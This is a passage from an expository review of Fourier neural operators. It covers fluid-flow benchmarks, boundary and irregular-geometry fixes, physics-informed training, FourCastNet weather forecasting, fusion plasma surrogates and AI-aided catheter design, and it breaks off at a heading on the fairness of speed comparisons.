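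The third and hardest problem was the Navier–Stokes equations for a two-dimensional fluid stirred by a fixed force. The input was the fluid's vorticity (how fast it spins at each point) for the first 10 units of time, and the output was the vorticity from then until a later end time. A pseudo-spectral solver generated the data on a 256 × 256 grid, which the group reduced to 64 × 64. The flow becomes more chaotic as the viscosity ν falls, so the group moved the end time from 50 to 30 and then to 20 as it lowered ν.

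They built two versions of the FNO. One predicts the next moment from the previous ten, then repeats this with its own output. The other treats time as a third dimension and predicts the whole trajectory at once. The comparison included three convolutional networks, one of which, TF-Net, was a specialised design for turbulence:

| Model | ν = 0.001, 1,000 examples | ν = 0.0001, 1,000 examples | ν = 0.0001, 10,000 examples | ν = 0.00001, 1,000 examples |
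|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO, whole trajectory | 0.9% | 19.2% | 8.2% | 18.9% |
| FNO, step by step | 1.3% | 15.6% | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| U-Net | 2.5% | 20.5% | 11.9% | 19.8% |
| TF-Net | 2.3% | 22.5% | 11.7% | 22.7% |
| ResNet | 7.0% | 28.7% | 23.1% | 27.5% |

An FNO had the lowest error in every column, but its error was still large for the more turbulent flows. Training on ten times as much data roughly halved that error. The whole-trajectory version has about 6.6 million weights, compared with the U-Net's 25 million. It did best when there was enough data for the difficulty of the flow, but the step-by-step version did better when there wasn't.

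The most striking result was the FNO's speed. On a 256 × 256 grid, it made a prediction in 0.005 seconds, 440 times as fast as the solver, which took 2.2 seconds. Li and colleagues used this speed to solve an inverse problem, inferring the fluid's starting state from noisy measurements at 49 points at time 50. Their method needed 30,000 simulations, each from a different guess. These took two and a half minutes with the FNO and over 18 hours with the solver, and both gave almost the same answer.

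However, generating the data and training the network had taken another 12 hours. The FNO therefore saved about a third of the time on the first inverse problem, and would save nearly all of it only on later ones. The solver was also more accurate than the FNO. Using a solver on a coarser grid would also have saved time, with some loss of accuracy, but Li and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

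They also took the whole-trajectory network they had trained on 64 × 64 points and 20 moments and ran it on 256 × 256 points and 80 moments without retraining. This is zero-shot super-resolution in both space and time, which none of the other networks in the comparison could do. The paper shows a predicted flow next to the true one, and they look much alike, but it doesn't report the error for this test. Researchers have since disputed how reliable such predictions are.

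### Boundaries that do not repeat

Fourier modes repeat, so the FFT treats a rod's right end as joined to its left end. If the left end is at 100 °C and the right end at 0 °C, the temperature appears to jump by 100 degrees at the join. A finite sum of smooth waves cannot reproduce a jump. It ripples on both sides and overshoots by about 9 percent of the jump's height, an effect called the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding more waves squeezes the ripples closer to the jump but does not remove the overshoot.

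Li and colleagues wrote that the FNO does not have this limitation because the pointwise path W keeps track of the boundary, and they cited the rock problem as evidence. The rock problem is a fairly mild test, since the pressure is zero along every edge and so matches on opposite sides. The whole-trajectory model of the fluid is a better test, because the flow at the end looks nothing like the flow at the start. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* still lists periodicity as a known limitation, although it notes that researchers increasingly use FNOs on non-periodic problems.

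The simplest remedy is padding. Engineers add points beyond the ends of the rod, fill them with zeros and run the network on the longer rod, but compute the training error only on the real part. The network's output in the padding doesn't affect the error, and according to Duruisseaux and colleagues the network generally produces a smooth transition there. The padding should be a fixed fraction of the rod's length. Ten extra points would cover a different distance on grids with different spacing, which would bring back the problem that convolutional networks have.

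Padding with zeros still creates a jump where the padding begins. Filling the padding with a mirror image of the data removes the jump but usually leaves a kink. Fourier continuation uses polynomials that match the data near both ends of the rod to calculate a smooth curve from one end around to the other. Many tasks don't need this, but it matters when engineers need accurate derivatives of the output near a boundary, for instance to check whether the output satisfies the PDE. Fourier continuation can amplify noise, so for noisy data Duruisseaux and colleagues suggest choosing padding values that keep the high frequencies as weak as possible.

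### Irregular shapes

The FFT also requires evenly spaced points in a rectangular box, but the points in a mesh around an aircraft are crowded near the surface. The modes can be computed directly from irregular points. *RIGNO* (2025) explains that this takes about n operations for each mode kept, which is practical if there are few modes. But if the number of modes grows with the grid, the number of operations approaches n² again. The result is also less accurate, because a plain sum over irregular points gives too much weight to the crowded regions and no longer approximates the Fourier integral well.

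*Fourier Neural Operator with Learned Deformations for PDEs on General Geometries* (2022) introduced another approach, Geo-FNO, which deforms the irregular region into a rectangle with a uniform grid. Engineers can specify the deformation or let a small network learn it together with the rest of the model. Only the first and last Fourier layers handle the irregular points, and the layers in between use the ordinary FFT. The deformation has to be smooth and reversible, which rules out some shapes. For example, a plate with a hole can't be deformed this way into a solid rectangle.

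The geometry-informed neural operator, or GINO, avoids deforming anything. It places a regular grid over the whole region and then works in three stages:

1. A graph neural operator, a descendant of the graph kernel network, carries the data from the irregular points to the regular grid.
2. An FNO processes the regular grid and spreads information across the whole region.
3. A second graph neural operator carries the result from the grid to whatever points the engineer asks for.

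Engineers can also supply the distance from each grid point to the nearest surface, which describes the object's shape. The graph layers handle the irregular points because the FNO needs a regular grid. The FNO handles long distances because it needs little computation to do so, whereas graph layers need a lot. For the surface of the Earth, a spherical version of the FNO replaces the waves with patterns that fit a sphere.

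### Lost detail

An FNO can recover some of the fine detail that its layers discard, but usually not all of it. This matters most in a rollout, where the model's output becomes its next input and small errors build up. *Mesh-Free Convolution* (2026) identifies the abrupt cutoff as one cause of predictions that become too smooth or drift out of step with the true waves. It proposes replacing the cutoff with a gradual, learned damping of the higher frequencies.

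Keeping more modes can make matters worse. A grid of 32 points can represent waves with up to 16 cycles. If a layer's output contains a wave with 10 cycles and the nonlinear function squares it, the result includes a wave with 20 cycles. On 32 points, this wave has exactly the same values as a wave with 12 cycles, an effect called aliasing. The next layer multiplies the false 12-cycle wave by R(12), and training adjusts R(12) to suit it. If engineers then run the network on 64 points, the wave appears correctly with 20 cycles, and R(12) is wrong for what remains in mode 12.

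When engineers plan to use a model on finer grids, Duruisseaux and colleagues strongly recommend keeping fewer modes than the training grid allows. On 32 points, that means keeping waves with up to about 8 cycles, since the square of an 8-cycle wave has 16 cycles, which the grid can still represent. Engineers can also switch to a finer grid just for the nonlinear function, then remove the waves that are too fine for the original grid before switching back.

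### Sharp fronts

A shock wave or the edge of a spreading pool of oil causes the same difficulty as a mismatched boundary, because a jump contains waves of every frequency. Fourier modes also extend across the whole region, so changing one to sharpen a front in one place affects the solution everywhere else.

One remedy is to add local kernels alongside the Fourier path. An ordinary convolutional layer covers a shorter distance as the grid gets finer. One way to fix this is to define the kernel over a fixed physical distance, such as 4 centimetres of the rod, and evaluate it at the grid points within that distance. Another is to let the kernel shrink but make it compute a derivative. Its weights must then add up to zero, and the layer divides the result by the grid spacing. With the weights −½, 0 and ½, for example, it approximates the slope of the temperature on any grid. Duruisseaux and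 colleagues warn that these derivative layers can fit the training grid too closely, and found that putting them early in the network helps.

Other designs change the building blocks. The wavelet neural operator applies its learned weights to wavelets instead of waves. A wavelet is a short pulse with a position and a size, so a front affects mainly the wavelets near it. U-FNO keeps the Fourier path and adds a small U-Net beside it. Its developers designed it for problems such as storing carbon dioxide underground, where the pressure varies smoothly over a wide area but the gas has a sharp edge. Because the U-Net path uses ordinary convolutions, U-FNO is tied to its training grid unless engineers adapt it.

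### Current practice

The standard software library for neural operators now uses a slightly different layer from the 2020 version. After the Fourier step and its nonlinear function, a small neural network processes the values at each point, and extra connections carry the layer's input past both stages. These changes make deep networks easier to train and preserve more fine detail. Duruisseaux and colleagues recommend starting with three to six layers. They suggest choosing the number of modes by plotting how much of the data's energy is at each frequency and keeping the lowest frequencies that together account for most of it. The number can differ between directions, for example in a flow that varies quickly across a channel but slowly along it.

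The number of weights grows quickly with the number of dimensions, so engineers often compress the matrices. The tensorised FNO stores them as products of much smaller tables, which typically reduces the number of weights by a factor of 5 to 20. This can also improve predictions when training data is scarce, because a network with fewer weights is less able to memorise its examples.

An FNO's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retrained tensorised FNOs on The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations from 16 areas of physics. The collection's creators had published error figures for several models but had done little or no tuning. Pincha and colleagues kept the creators' limit of 12 hours per training run and tried tens of settings for each dataset. Their errors were lower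 than those published for the FNO and tensorised FNO on 15 of 17 tasks. The error fell by a factor of 27 on shallow-water flow over a planet and by a factor of more than 75 on one type of fluid mixing. The best number of modes ranged from 32 to 256, depending on the task.

Anandkumar is an author of both this study and the guide, and both argue that poor settings explain many of the FNO's bad results. The study supports that argument for The Well, since it used the same software that produced the original figures. It does not show that the FNO is better than other designs, because nobody gave the convolutional networks the same tuning. On six of the 17 tasks, at least one model in the original benchmark had a lower error than the tuned FNO, even without that tuning.

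## From 2021: training on the equations as well as on data

The networks described so far learn only from a solver's output, and producing that output can take longer than training. In *Learning Data-Efficient and Generalizable Neural Operators via Fundamental Physics Knowledge*, Ma, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) measured 2.8 seconds per step for a two-dimensional flow on a 256 × 256 grid. At that rate, a 1,000-step simulation takes 46 minutes, and a training set of 1,000 such simulations takes a month on one graphics processor.

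A network also learns the solver's errors. If the solver's grid is so coarse that heat fades too slowly in the training examples, a network that fits them perfectly will reproduce that error.

Engineers usually have the equation they built the solver from. They can put a predicted field into that equation and check how well it fits, without running the solver. Accelerated Understanding also uses feedback from equations in training, but the idea comes from earlier academic work.

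### The PDE residual

The PDE residual is the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy the equation at each point. For the heat equation and a predicted temperature û, it is

r = û_t − ν û_xx

Take the ring from the previous section, with ν = 0.01 and a starting temperature of sin(2πx). The true wave decays at a rate of ν(2π)² = 0.395. Suppose that a model has learned a rate of 0.36, so that it predicts

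û(x, t) = e^(−0.36t) sin(2πx)

Then û_t is −0.36û and ν û_xx is −0.395û, so the residual is 0.035û. At the top of the wave at time 1, û is 0.698 and the residual is 0.024. The calculation doesn't use the true temperature there, which is 0.674. The residual has the same sign as û, so the predicted wave is shrinking too slowly. Adjusting the weights to reduce the squared residual moves the rate from 0.36 towards 0.395.

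Training also has to penalise errors in the starting state and at the boundaries, because a wrong solution can still have a small residual. For example, a ring at zero degrees throughout satisfies the heat equation exactly but has the wrong starting temperature.

### Physics-informed neural networks

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis used the residual to train physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs. A PINN takes in one place and time and puts out the temperature there. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

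loss = average of r² + α × (boundary error)² + β × (starting error)²

where α and β set the importance of each term. A program computes the derivatives in r by applying the chain rule through the network's layers. The method needs no solver runs and no grid, only a set of points at which to check the equation.

A trained PINN represents a single solution, so a new starting temperature means training again. Training a PINN is therefore an alternative to running a solver once, and is usually no faster. *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?* (Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues, 2023) compared PINNs with a standard type of solver on three kinds of equation in up to three dimensions, and the PINNs did not outperform it in solution time or accuracy. Anandkumar also writes that PINNs are typically no faster than solvers, even when training succeeds.

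Training often fails, sometimes on very simple problems. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) tested a PINN on the equation u_t + βu_x = 0, which moves a wave around a ring at speed β without changing its shape. For speeds above 10, the PINN's error was almost 100 percent, despite extensive tuning. The network was large enough to represent the solution, since it did far better when the researchers started training at a low speed and raised it gradually. Training on one short stretch of time after another also helped. Across their tests, these two methods reduced errors by as much as 10 to 100 times.

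### The physics-informed neural operator

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations*, used the residual to train a neural operator, which learns the solutions for a whole family of inputs. Their physics-informed neural operator (PINO) is usually an FNO with a different loss:

loss = data loss + λ × residual loss

The data loss compares predictions with a solver's results, as before. The residual loss needs only inputs, so engineers can generate as many new starting temperatures as they like without running the solver on them.

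The two losses can also use different grids. An FNO can give its output on any grid, so engineers can compare that output with coarse simulations, which take little compute, and check the equation on a finer grid. The equation then restricts the small details that are missing from the coarse data.

After training, engineers can tune the model on a single case. They start from its prediction and keep reducing the residual for that case, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the prediction. This is similar to training a PINN, but it starts much closer to the answer.

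Li and colleagues trained one set of models on coarse data alone and another on the same data plus a residual on a finer grid. The last number in some of the grids below is the number of moments in time:

| Problem | Data grid | Residual grid | Test grid | Error, data only | Error, data and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 32 × 25 | 128 × 100 | 128 × 100 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Water in patchy rock | 11 × 11 | 61 × 61 | 211 × 211 | 9.5% | 1.6% |
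| Kolmogorov flow | 64 × 64 × 33 | 256 × 256 × 65 | 256 × 256 × 65 | 8.3% | 6.0% |

The residual helped most where the data grid was too coarse for the problem, as with the rock, where an 11 × 11 grid cannot resolve the patches. It helped least on Kolmogorov flow, a chaotic flow driven by a wave-shaped force.

The models could also learn from the equation alone, without solver data. Their error was then 6.2 percent for Kolmogorov flow and 1.5 percent for the rock, compared with 1.2 percent for the rock when trained with data. But on a flow that builds up slowly over 50 units of time, training from scratch on the residual left an error above 50 percent. With 4,800 solver examples, PINO's error on this flow was 2.9 percent, only slightly lower than the ordinary FNO's 3.0 percent. Tuning PINO on each case reduced its error to 1.8 percent.

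Tuning makes the model much slower, though. For a longer Kolmogorov flow, the tuned model took about eight minutes per case and had an error of 0.9 percent, while a PINN took 76 minutes and had an error of 18.7 percent. Li and colleagues report a 400-fold speed-up over a conventional solver, but that is for the untuned model. Such figures also depend on the choice of solver. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found that 60 of 76 articles claiming to beat a standard method on a fluid problem had used a weak baseline.

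### Accurate derivatives

The residual is only as accurate as the derivatives in it. Differences between neighbouring grid points are quick to compute but need a fine grid to be accurate. Applying the chain rule through the whole network is accurate but uses a lot of memory. The derivative of a wave e^(2πikx) is the same wave multiplied by 2πik, so a program can also differentiate an FNO's output by taking its Fourier transform, multiplying each mode by 2πik and transforming back, much as a Fourier layer does.

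This works well on a ring. But on a rod whose ends don't match, differentiation amplifies the Gibbs ripples because it multiplies each wave by its frequency, so an error barely visible in the temperature can dominate the residual.

*FC-PINO* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by applying Fourier continuation, the smooth extension described earlier, before the first layer. The network works on the extended rod throughout, and the program takes derivatives there before cutting the result back to the original length. On a version of Burgers' equation, the standard PINO converged to a wrong solution with a residual loss of about 2. Padding with zeros inside the network reduced the loss to about 10⁻⁸, and Fourier continuation reduced it to between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹². This precision matters to mathematicians looking for flows whose speed becomes infinite, but many engineering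 problems don't need it.

### Why the residual is hard to minimise

Even with exact derivatives, training on the residual can be very slow. The second derivative multiplies a wave with k cycles by (2πk)², and squaring the residual turns this into a factor proportional to k⁴. An error in a wave with 10 cycles counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in a wave with one cycle. Gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid overshooting on the short waves, so it corrects the long ones very slowly, even though they often make up most of the solution. The simple solver for the heated rod had a similar problem, since a finer grid forced it to take shorter time steps.

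Wen, Mishra and Zeinhofer (2026), in *Preconditioned Physics-Informed Neural Operator Training*, identify this imbalance as the main reason training on equations alone has worked only on simple problems. They pass the residual through a fast, approximate solver before squaring it, which removes most of the extra weight on short waves. On Poisson's equation, the two-dimensional version of the heated rod with cold ends, PINO trained without data had an error of 33.1 percent. The new method reduced this to 5.1 percent, close to the 4.7 percent of a network trained on solver data. On the other two equations they tried, it was less accurate than training on data for one and more accurate for the other. They still call training on solver data the "gold standard for almost all applications".

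### Other ways to use the equation

Several groups use the equation without relying on the residual throughout training. Ma and colleagues removed the pressure and viscosity terms from the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which cut the computation for each simulation step by a factor of about 24. They then used half of their simulation computation on the simplified equation and trained one network on data from both versions. Its error on the full equation was 1.8 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for a network trained only on full simulations with a similar total amount of computation. At five times the training viscosity, the errors were 2.2 and 8.3 percent. The benefit was much smaller for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of rippling flame fronts, where the error fell from 0.37 to 0.34 percent.

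*Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2026) splits an equation into its terms instead. For a two-dimensional fluid, a neural operator computes the combined effect of the pressure and the flow carrying itself along, while a fixed finite-difference formula computes the effect of viscosity. The sum is the rate at which the velocity changes, which a conventional time-stepping method uses to calculate the velocity at later times. Because viscosity appears as a separate number, engineers can change it without retraining the neural operator.

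With an FNO, the split model had an error of 3.0 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for a network that predicted the next state directly. A single network that predicted the rate of change, without splitting the terms, had an error of 3.3 percent. With unfamiliar starting states and viscosities, the errors were 11.6 percent for the split model, 48.2 percent for the network that predicted the next state and 12.8 percent for the single rate network. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting a rate of change, not from separating the terms.

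A third approach is to train on the residual first and on solver data afterwards. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators*, found that an FNO trained this way on Burgers' equation with 200 solver trajectories beat one trained on 2,000 trajectories without the residual. They also found that using the residual to choose which inputs to simulate was no more reliable than choosing at random.

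### Can a model surpass its training data?

Anandkumar writes that a physics-informed neural operator "can potentially surpass the accuracy of the training data". This is possible because the equation provides information that the data lack. A model trained on the equation alone has no solver errors to learn, but its accuracy depends on how finely the engineers compute the residual. When Li and colleagues trained a model of Kolmogorov flow by minimizing only the residual, the error fell to 0.34 percent on their finest grid with their shortest time step. With a time step eight times as long, it stayed above 31 percent on every spatial grid they tried.

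A model trained on both data and an equation will usually end up between them when they disagree. Suppose that a poor solver's data imply a decay rate of 0.36 for the wave on the ring, while the equation implies 0.395. If the two losses were the squared distances from these rates, with equal weights, the total loss would be lowest at about 0.377. This rate is more accurate than the one from the data but less accurate than the one from the equation. Increasing λ, or tuning on the residual alone, would bring it closer to 0.395.

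The PINO results in the table above are good evidence that an equation can supply detail missing from coarse data. They do not directly test Anandkumar's claim, because they compare PINO with another network, not with the solver that produced the data.

Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, did make that comparison, and found that a network can sometimes beat its solver without using the equation in training. One of their examples is the heat equation. On a ring of 16 points with σ = 0.2, one step of an implicit solver multiplies a wave with two cycles by 0.895 and a wave with four cycles by 0.714. The exact factors are 0.884 and 0.611. Suppose a model uses the simple update rule from the heated rod, with σ as its only adjustable weight, and is trained on the solver's results for the two-cycle wave. It matches the solver's 0.895 when σ is 0.179. It then multiplies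 the four-cycle wave by 0.642, which is much closer to the exact 0.611 than the solver's 0.714 is. The model does better here because the solver damps short waves too little and the form of the model's rule happens to damp them more.

Larger networks can do this too. Koehler and Thuerey trained several designs, including an FNO, to imitate one step of an inaccurate solver for a moving wave. None could beat the solver on the first step, but nearly all became more accurate than the solver over a rollout. When the test included waves absent from training, only a convolutional network clearly beat the solver. The effect depends on the equation, the network, the solver's errors and the length of the rollout, and an accurate solver leaves less room for improvement. Koehler and Thuerey also cite a study in which networks learned the errors in their training simulations instead of correcting them.

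### When the equation misleads

The residual can improve on the data only if the equation is right. If engineers trained with ν = 0.009 when the true value was 0.01, the equation would imply a decay rate of 0.355. The model with a rate of 0.36 would then have a residual of only 0.005û, while a correct model would have one of 0.039û, so training would move a correct model away from the true rate. Zhang and Liang likewise find that starting with mismatched physics can make the final predictions worse, especially where there are too few solver examples to correct the mistake. If part of the physics is unknown, engineers may be unable to write a full residual and have to rely on measurements.

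Even when the equation is correct, a prediction can have a small residual and a large error. On the ring, the residual of the model with a rate of 0.36 is always 3.5 percent of the predicted temperature, but the error builds up, so the prediction is 3.5 percent too high at time 1 and 42 percent too high at time 10. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) describes how to turn a bound on the residual into a guaranteed bound on the error. Each equation needs its own mathematical estimate of how strongly it amplifies small disturbances.

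The residual can even be zero for a wrong solution. For example, a rod might be made of two materials, with the left half conducting heat three times as well as the right. The left end is held at 100 °C and the right end at 0 °C. Once the temperature stops changing, it must follow a straight line within each half. Any two straight lines that meet at the joint have zero residual inside both halves, whether the joint is at 20 °C or 75 °C. Only 75 °C is correct, because it is the only temperature at which heat leaves the joint as fast as it enters. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) reports this failure in one of its benchmarks and avoids it by treating the heat flow as a second unknown function, with its own equation.

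Badly balanced losses cause other errors. If the penalty for a wrong starting state is too small, training may produce a smooth field that satisfies the equation but solves a different problem. If it is too large, the network may fit the starting state well but what happens afterwards poorly. Ganeshram and colleagues note that the loss terms can also push the network's weights in different directions. They chose the balance by trying many settings or by using a method that adjusts it during training. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that giving the residual less weight made training easier, but the resulting solutions did not satisfy the equation.

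In chaotic flows, small errors grow exponentially, so a long prediction drifts from the true trajectory even when its residual is very small. Researchers often try to predict long-term statistics instead, such as the average strength of eddies of each size. *Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems* (2024) trains a neural operator on coarse simulations, then on a smaller number of fine ones, and finally on the residual on a fine grid. It then runs the model on a coarse grid until the statistics settle. Fine simulations take a lot of computation, and training on the residual reduces the number needed.

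## 2022 to 2026: weather, fusion and device design

Neural operators have had their best-known practical success in weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic and therefore hard to predict, but forecasters have decades of global data for training a network. They also run simulations every day that take a lot of computing power, so a faster method is useful immediately.

### FourCastNet

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a numerical solver called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which tracks more than 150 variables at more than 50 heights. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to forecast from just 20 variables, including wind, temperature, pressure and humidity, on a 720 × 1440 grid whose points are about 30 kilometres apart at the equator. The network predicts the same variables six hours ahead,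 so a week's forecast takes 28 steps.

The training examples came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces by combining observations with the output of a numerical model. Snapshots six hours apart from 1979 to 2015 gave 54,020 examples. The researchers first trained the network to predict one step ahead, then trained it on two steps in a row, using its first prediction as the input for the second. Training took 16 hours on 64 graphics processors.

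This first version combines a Fourier neural operator with a vision Transformer, a Transformer designed for images. It divides the map into patches. If each patch covers 8 × 8 points, there are 16,200 patches, and a standard Transformer would compare about 262 million pairs of them in each layer. FourCastNet instead applies the FFT across the patches, passes every mode through the same small network, sets weak values to zero and transforms back. Sharing one network requires far fewer weights than the original FNO, which has a separate matrix for each mode.

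In tests on weather from 2018, FourCastNet was about as accurate as the IFS for up to three days ahead and slightly less accurate for the rest of the week. For forecasts of up to two days, it did better than the IFS on some measures of rain, wind and temperature. It produced a week's forecast in less than two seconds.

This speed is most useful for ensembles, in which forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting states and use the spread of the results to estimate how uncertain the forecast is. Pathak and colleagues made 100 forecasts of Hurricane Michael, starting three days before it reached Florida in October 2018. The ensemble followed the storm's path well but underestimated how sharply the pressure at its centre fell on the second day. Anandkumar writes that FourCastNet later predicted Hurricanes Lee and Beryl several days before traditional models did, but adds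 that a few successes are not enough for a scientific claim. Some AI weather models fail on "gray swans", events too rare to appear in the training data.

### Waves that fit a sphere

The FFT treats a map of the Earth as flat. It correctly joins the map's left and right edges, but it joins the top to the bottom as well, which makes the North Pole a neighbour of the South Pole. The FFT also ignores how points within a row get closer together towards the poles. On FourCastNet's grid, neighbouring points along a row are 28 kilometres apart at the equator but about 120 metres apart a quarter of a degree from the pole. A wave with 100 cycles around the globe is 400 kilometres long at the equator and less than 2 kilometres long in that polar row, yet the network applies the same weights to both.

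*Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2023) replaced these waves with spherical harmonics, the natural waves of a sphere. Each harmonic has a degree, which measures how fine its pattern is. A pattern of degree 1 is warm on one half of the globe and cold on the other. Three such patterns, with their axes at right angles, can be combined to make the warm half face any direction. Rotating the globe mixes these three patterns but never produces one of degree 2.

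The spherical layer therefore uses one matrix for all the patterns of a given degree. As a result, rotating the layer's input rotates its output in the same way, a property called equivariance. Sharing matrices also reduces the number of weights. For degrees up to 360, the layer needs about 360 matrices, whereas a separate matrix for each pattern would take about 65,000 by the researchers' formula. The Earth has mountains and oceans in particular places, so the network also learns a map of position-dependent information.

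In five-day forecasts, the spherical and flat versions had similar accuracy. In longer runs, the flat version stayed stable for 25 days, or 100 steps, and the spherical one for a year, or 1,460 steps. Simulating a year took 13 minutes on one graphics processor. Stability only means that the predicted winds and temperatures remain plausible. A stable model can be useful for studying seasons and climate, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day a year ahead. According to *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026), several weather and climate models now use the spherical FNO.

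### FourCastNet 3

*FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) removed the Transformer backbone. It has eight neural operator blocks, most of which use local filters instead of spherical harmonics. Each filter covers a small area of the sphere and can have a direction, which suits air flowing around a mountain range. The local filters resemble the finite differences in a conventional solver, and the global filters, which use spherical harmonics, resemble the spectral method in the IFS.

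The other major change was to train the model to produce ensembles. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to blur its forecasts. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 10 or 14 °C. Predicting 12 always gives a squared error of 4, while predicting 10 gives either 0 or 16, an average of 8. The network therefore learns to predict 12, even though the temperature will be either 10 or 14.

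FourCastNet 3 uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole ensemble with what happened:

CRPS = average |xᵢ − y| − ½ average |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here y is the observed value, the xᵢ are the ensemble members' predictions, and the second average runs over all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better. Suppose the temperature will be either 10 or 14 °C. If both members of a two-member ensemble predict 12 °C, the score is 2 in either case. If one member predicts 10 °C and the other 14 °C, the first average is 2 and the second term is 1, so the ensemble that covers both possibilities gets a better score of 1.

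The CRPS can still give a good score to impossible weather if it is applied at each place separately. Shuffling the members' values independently at every point would leave the score unchanged but turn each map into a random patchwork. Bonev and colleagues therefore also apply the score to the spherical harmonics, so that weather patterns of every size have realistic strengths. The model takes in random patterns that vary smoothly across the globe and over time to make the members differ.

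They trained the model on ERA5 data from 1980 to 2016, this time with hourly starting points, about 324,000 in all. The main stage used 1,024 graphics processors for 78 hours. Two shorter stages trained it on four-step rollouts and on recent years. Training took 89,600 processor-hours in total, on faster chips than those used for the 2022 model, which took 1,024 processor-hours.

On forecasts for 2020, FourCastNet 3 was more accurate than the IFS ensemble and nearly matched GenCast, Google DeepMind's AI ensemble model. Its 50-member ensembles were well calibrated, meaning their spread roughly matched the actual errors. A 15-day forecast took one minute on one graphics processor. A 60-day forecast took less than four minutes and remained stable and sharp throughout. Unlike the 2022 version, FourCastNet 3 does not yet predict rain.

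### Does the sphere prevent blow-ups?

Anandkumar attributes FourCastNet's long-term stability to its spherical design. She writes that other AI weather models use Transformers or graph networks that assume a rectangular domain, so distortions build up near the poles until the forecast becomes unstable.

The results from the flat and spherical FNOs support part of this argument. The two had similar designs and used the same data, and the spherical one lasted more than 14 times as long. But her description does not fit all the other models. Bonev and colleagues noted in 2023 that GraphCast, a graph network from Google DeepMind, works on a mesh that covers the sphere but was not stable beyond a few weeks. A spherical mesh alone therefore does not prevent a blow-up. The only earlier model in their survey that was stable for longer was a convolutional network on a cube wrapped around the globe,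 at a much lower resolution. Transformers can also be adapted to a sphere.

The FourCastNet 3 paper of July 2025, the most recent comparison, found a different problem in GenCast and AIFS-CRPS, an ensemble version of ECMWF's own AI model. Both gradually accumulate too much fine detail, which in numerical models can be an early sign of a blow-up. FourCastNet 3 kept the strength of its patterns within about 20 percent of the correct value at every scale. Its developers, who made the comparison themselves, suggest that both the spherical design and the new training score are responsible, but the comparison does not separate the two effects. Overall, the evidence shows that spherical geometry made one type of neural operator much more stable, but not that graph networks or Transformers must fail.

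### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, an electrically charged gas. Operators need to know how the plasma will move before it touches the walls or becomes unstable, but detailed simulations can take many hours on a supercomputer.

*Fourier Neural Operator for Plasma Modelling* (2023) reports that an FNO trained on such simulations made predictions about a million times faster than the solver. A longer paper, *Plasma Surrogate Modelling using Fourier Neural Operators* (2023), repeats the figure and reports a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁵ in normalised units, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.003. Latent Space also gives the million-fold figure and adds that a few thousand examples are enough to predict disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly becomes unstable.

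The researchers also trained the FNO on images from cameras inside MAST, a British tokamak. It predicted an entire experimental run in half the time the run took. This result is more directly relevant to controlling a reactor than the million-fold speedup over a solver, because a model used for control has to keep up with the plasma.

### Inverse design and the catheter

A simulation predicts how a given shape will perform, while inverse design starts with the desired performance and looks for a shape that achieves it. A differentiable model makes this search much faster because it shows which small changes to a shape would bring it closer to the target.

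The heated rod with cold ends is a simple example. Suppose an engineer wants to keep the middle of the rod cool and can move a heater of strength 1 along it. With the heater at y = 0.4, the Green's function gives a temperature of 0.2 in the middle. When the heater is left of the middle, the temperature in the middle is 0.5y, so its derivative with respect to y is 0.5. Moving the heater 0.1 to the left therefore lowers the temperature by 0.05, to 0.15.

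A real design might have 20 adjustable numbers. With an ordinary solver, an engineer could change each one slightly and rerun the simulation, which takes 20 extra runs for every design improvement. A neural operator lets the engineer apply the chain rule backwards through the network and get all 20 derivatives with about as much computation as a few predictions. A program then changes the design slightly in the best direction and repeats the process.

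If the search moves beyond the range of the training examples, a design may look excellent only because the network's prediction is wrong, so engineers have to check the final shape with a solver or an experiment.

*AI-aided Geometric Design of Anti-infection Catheters* (2023) describes a device design project from simulation to physical testing. Bacteria can swim upstream through a urinary catheter and infect the patient. The researchers first simulated the fluid and the bacteria to learn how the tube's shape could stop them. They then trained an FNO to predict where the bacteria would go and used it to optimise the shape. They tested the design with *E. coli* in thin, nearly flat channels and made 3D-printed catheters to test at clinical flow rates.

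Anandkumar reports that the new shape reduced bacterial contamination about a hundredfold and needed only one set of experiments for validation. These were laboratory tests, not trials in patients. Because the project tested real prototypes, its main result does not depend on the network's accuracy. However, the tests do not show how good a shape the researchers could have found with the solver alone. People worked out the basic mechanism, and the network then optimised the details.

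### How fair are the speed comparisons?

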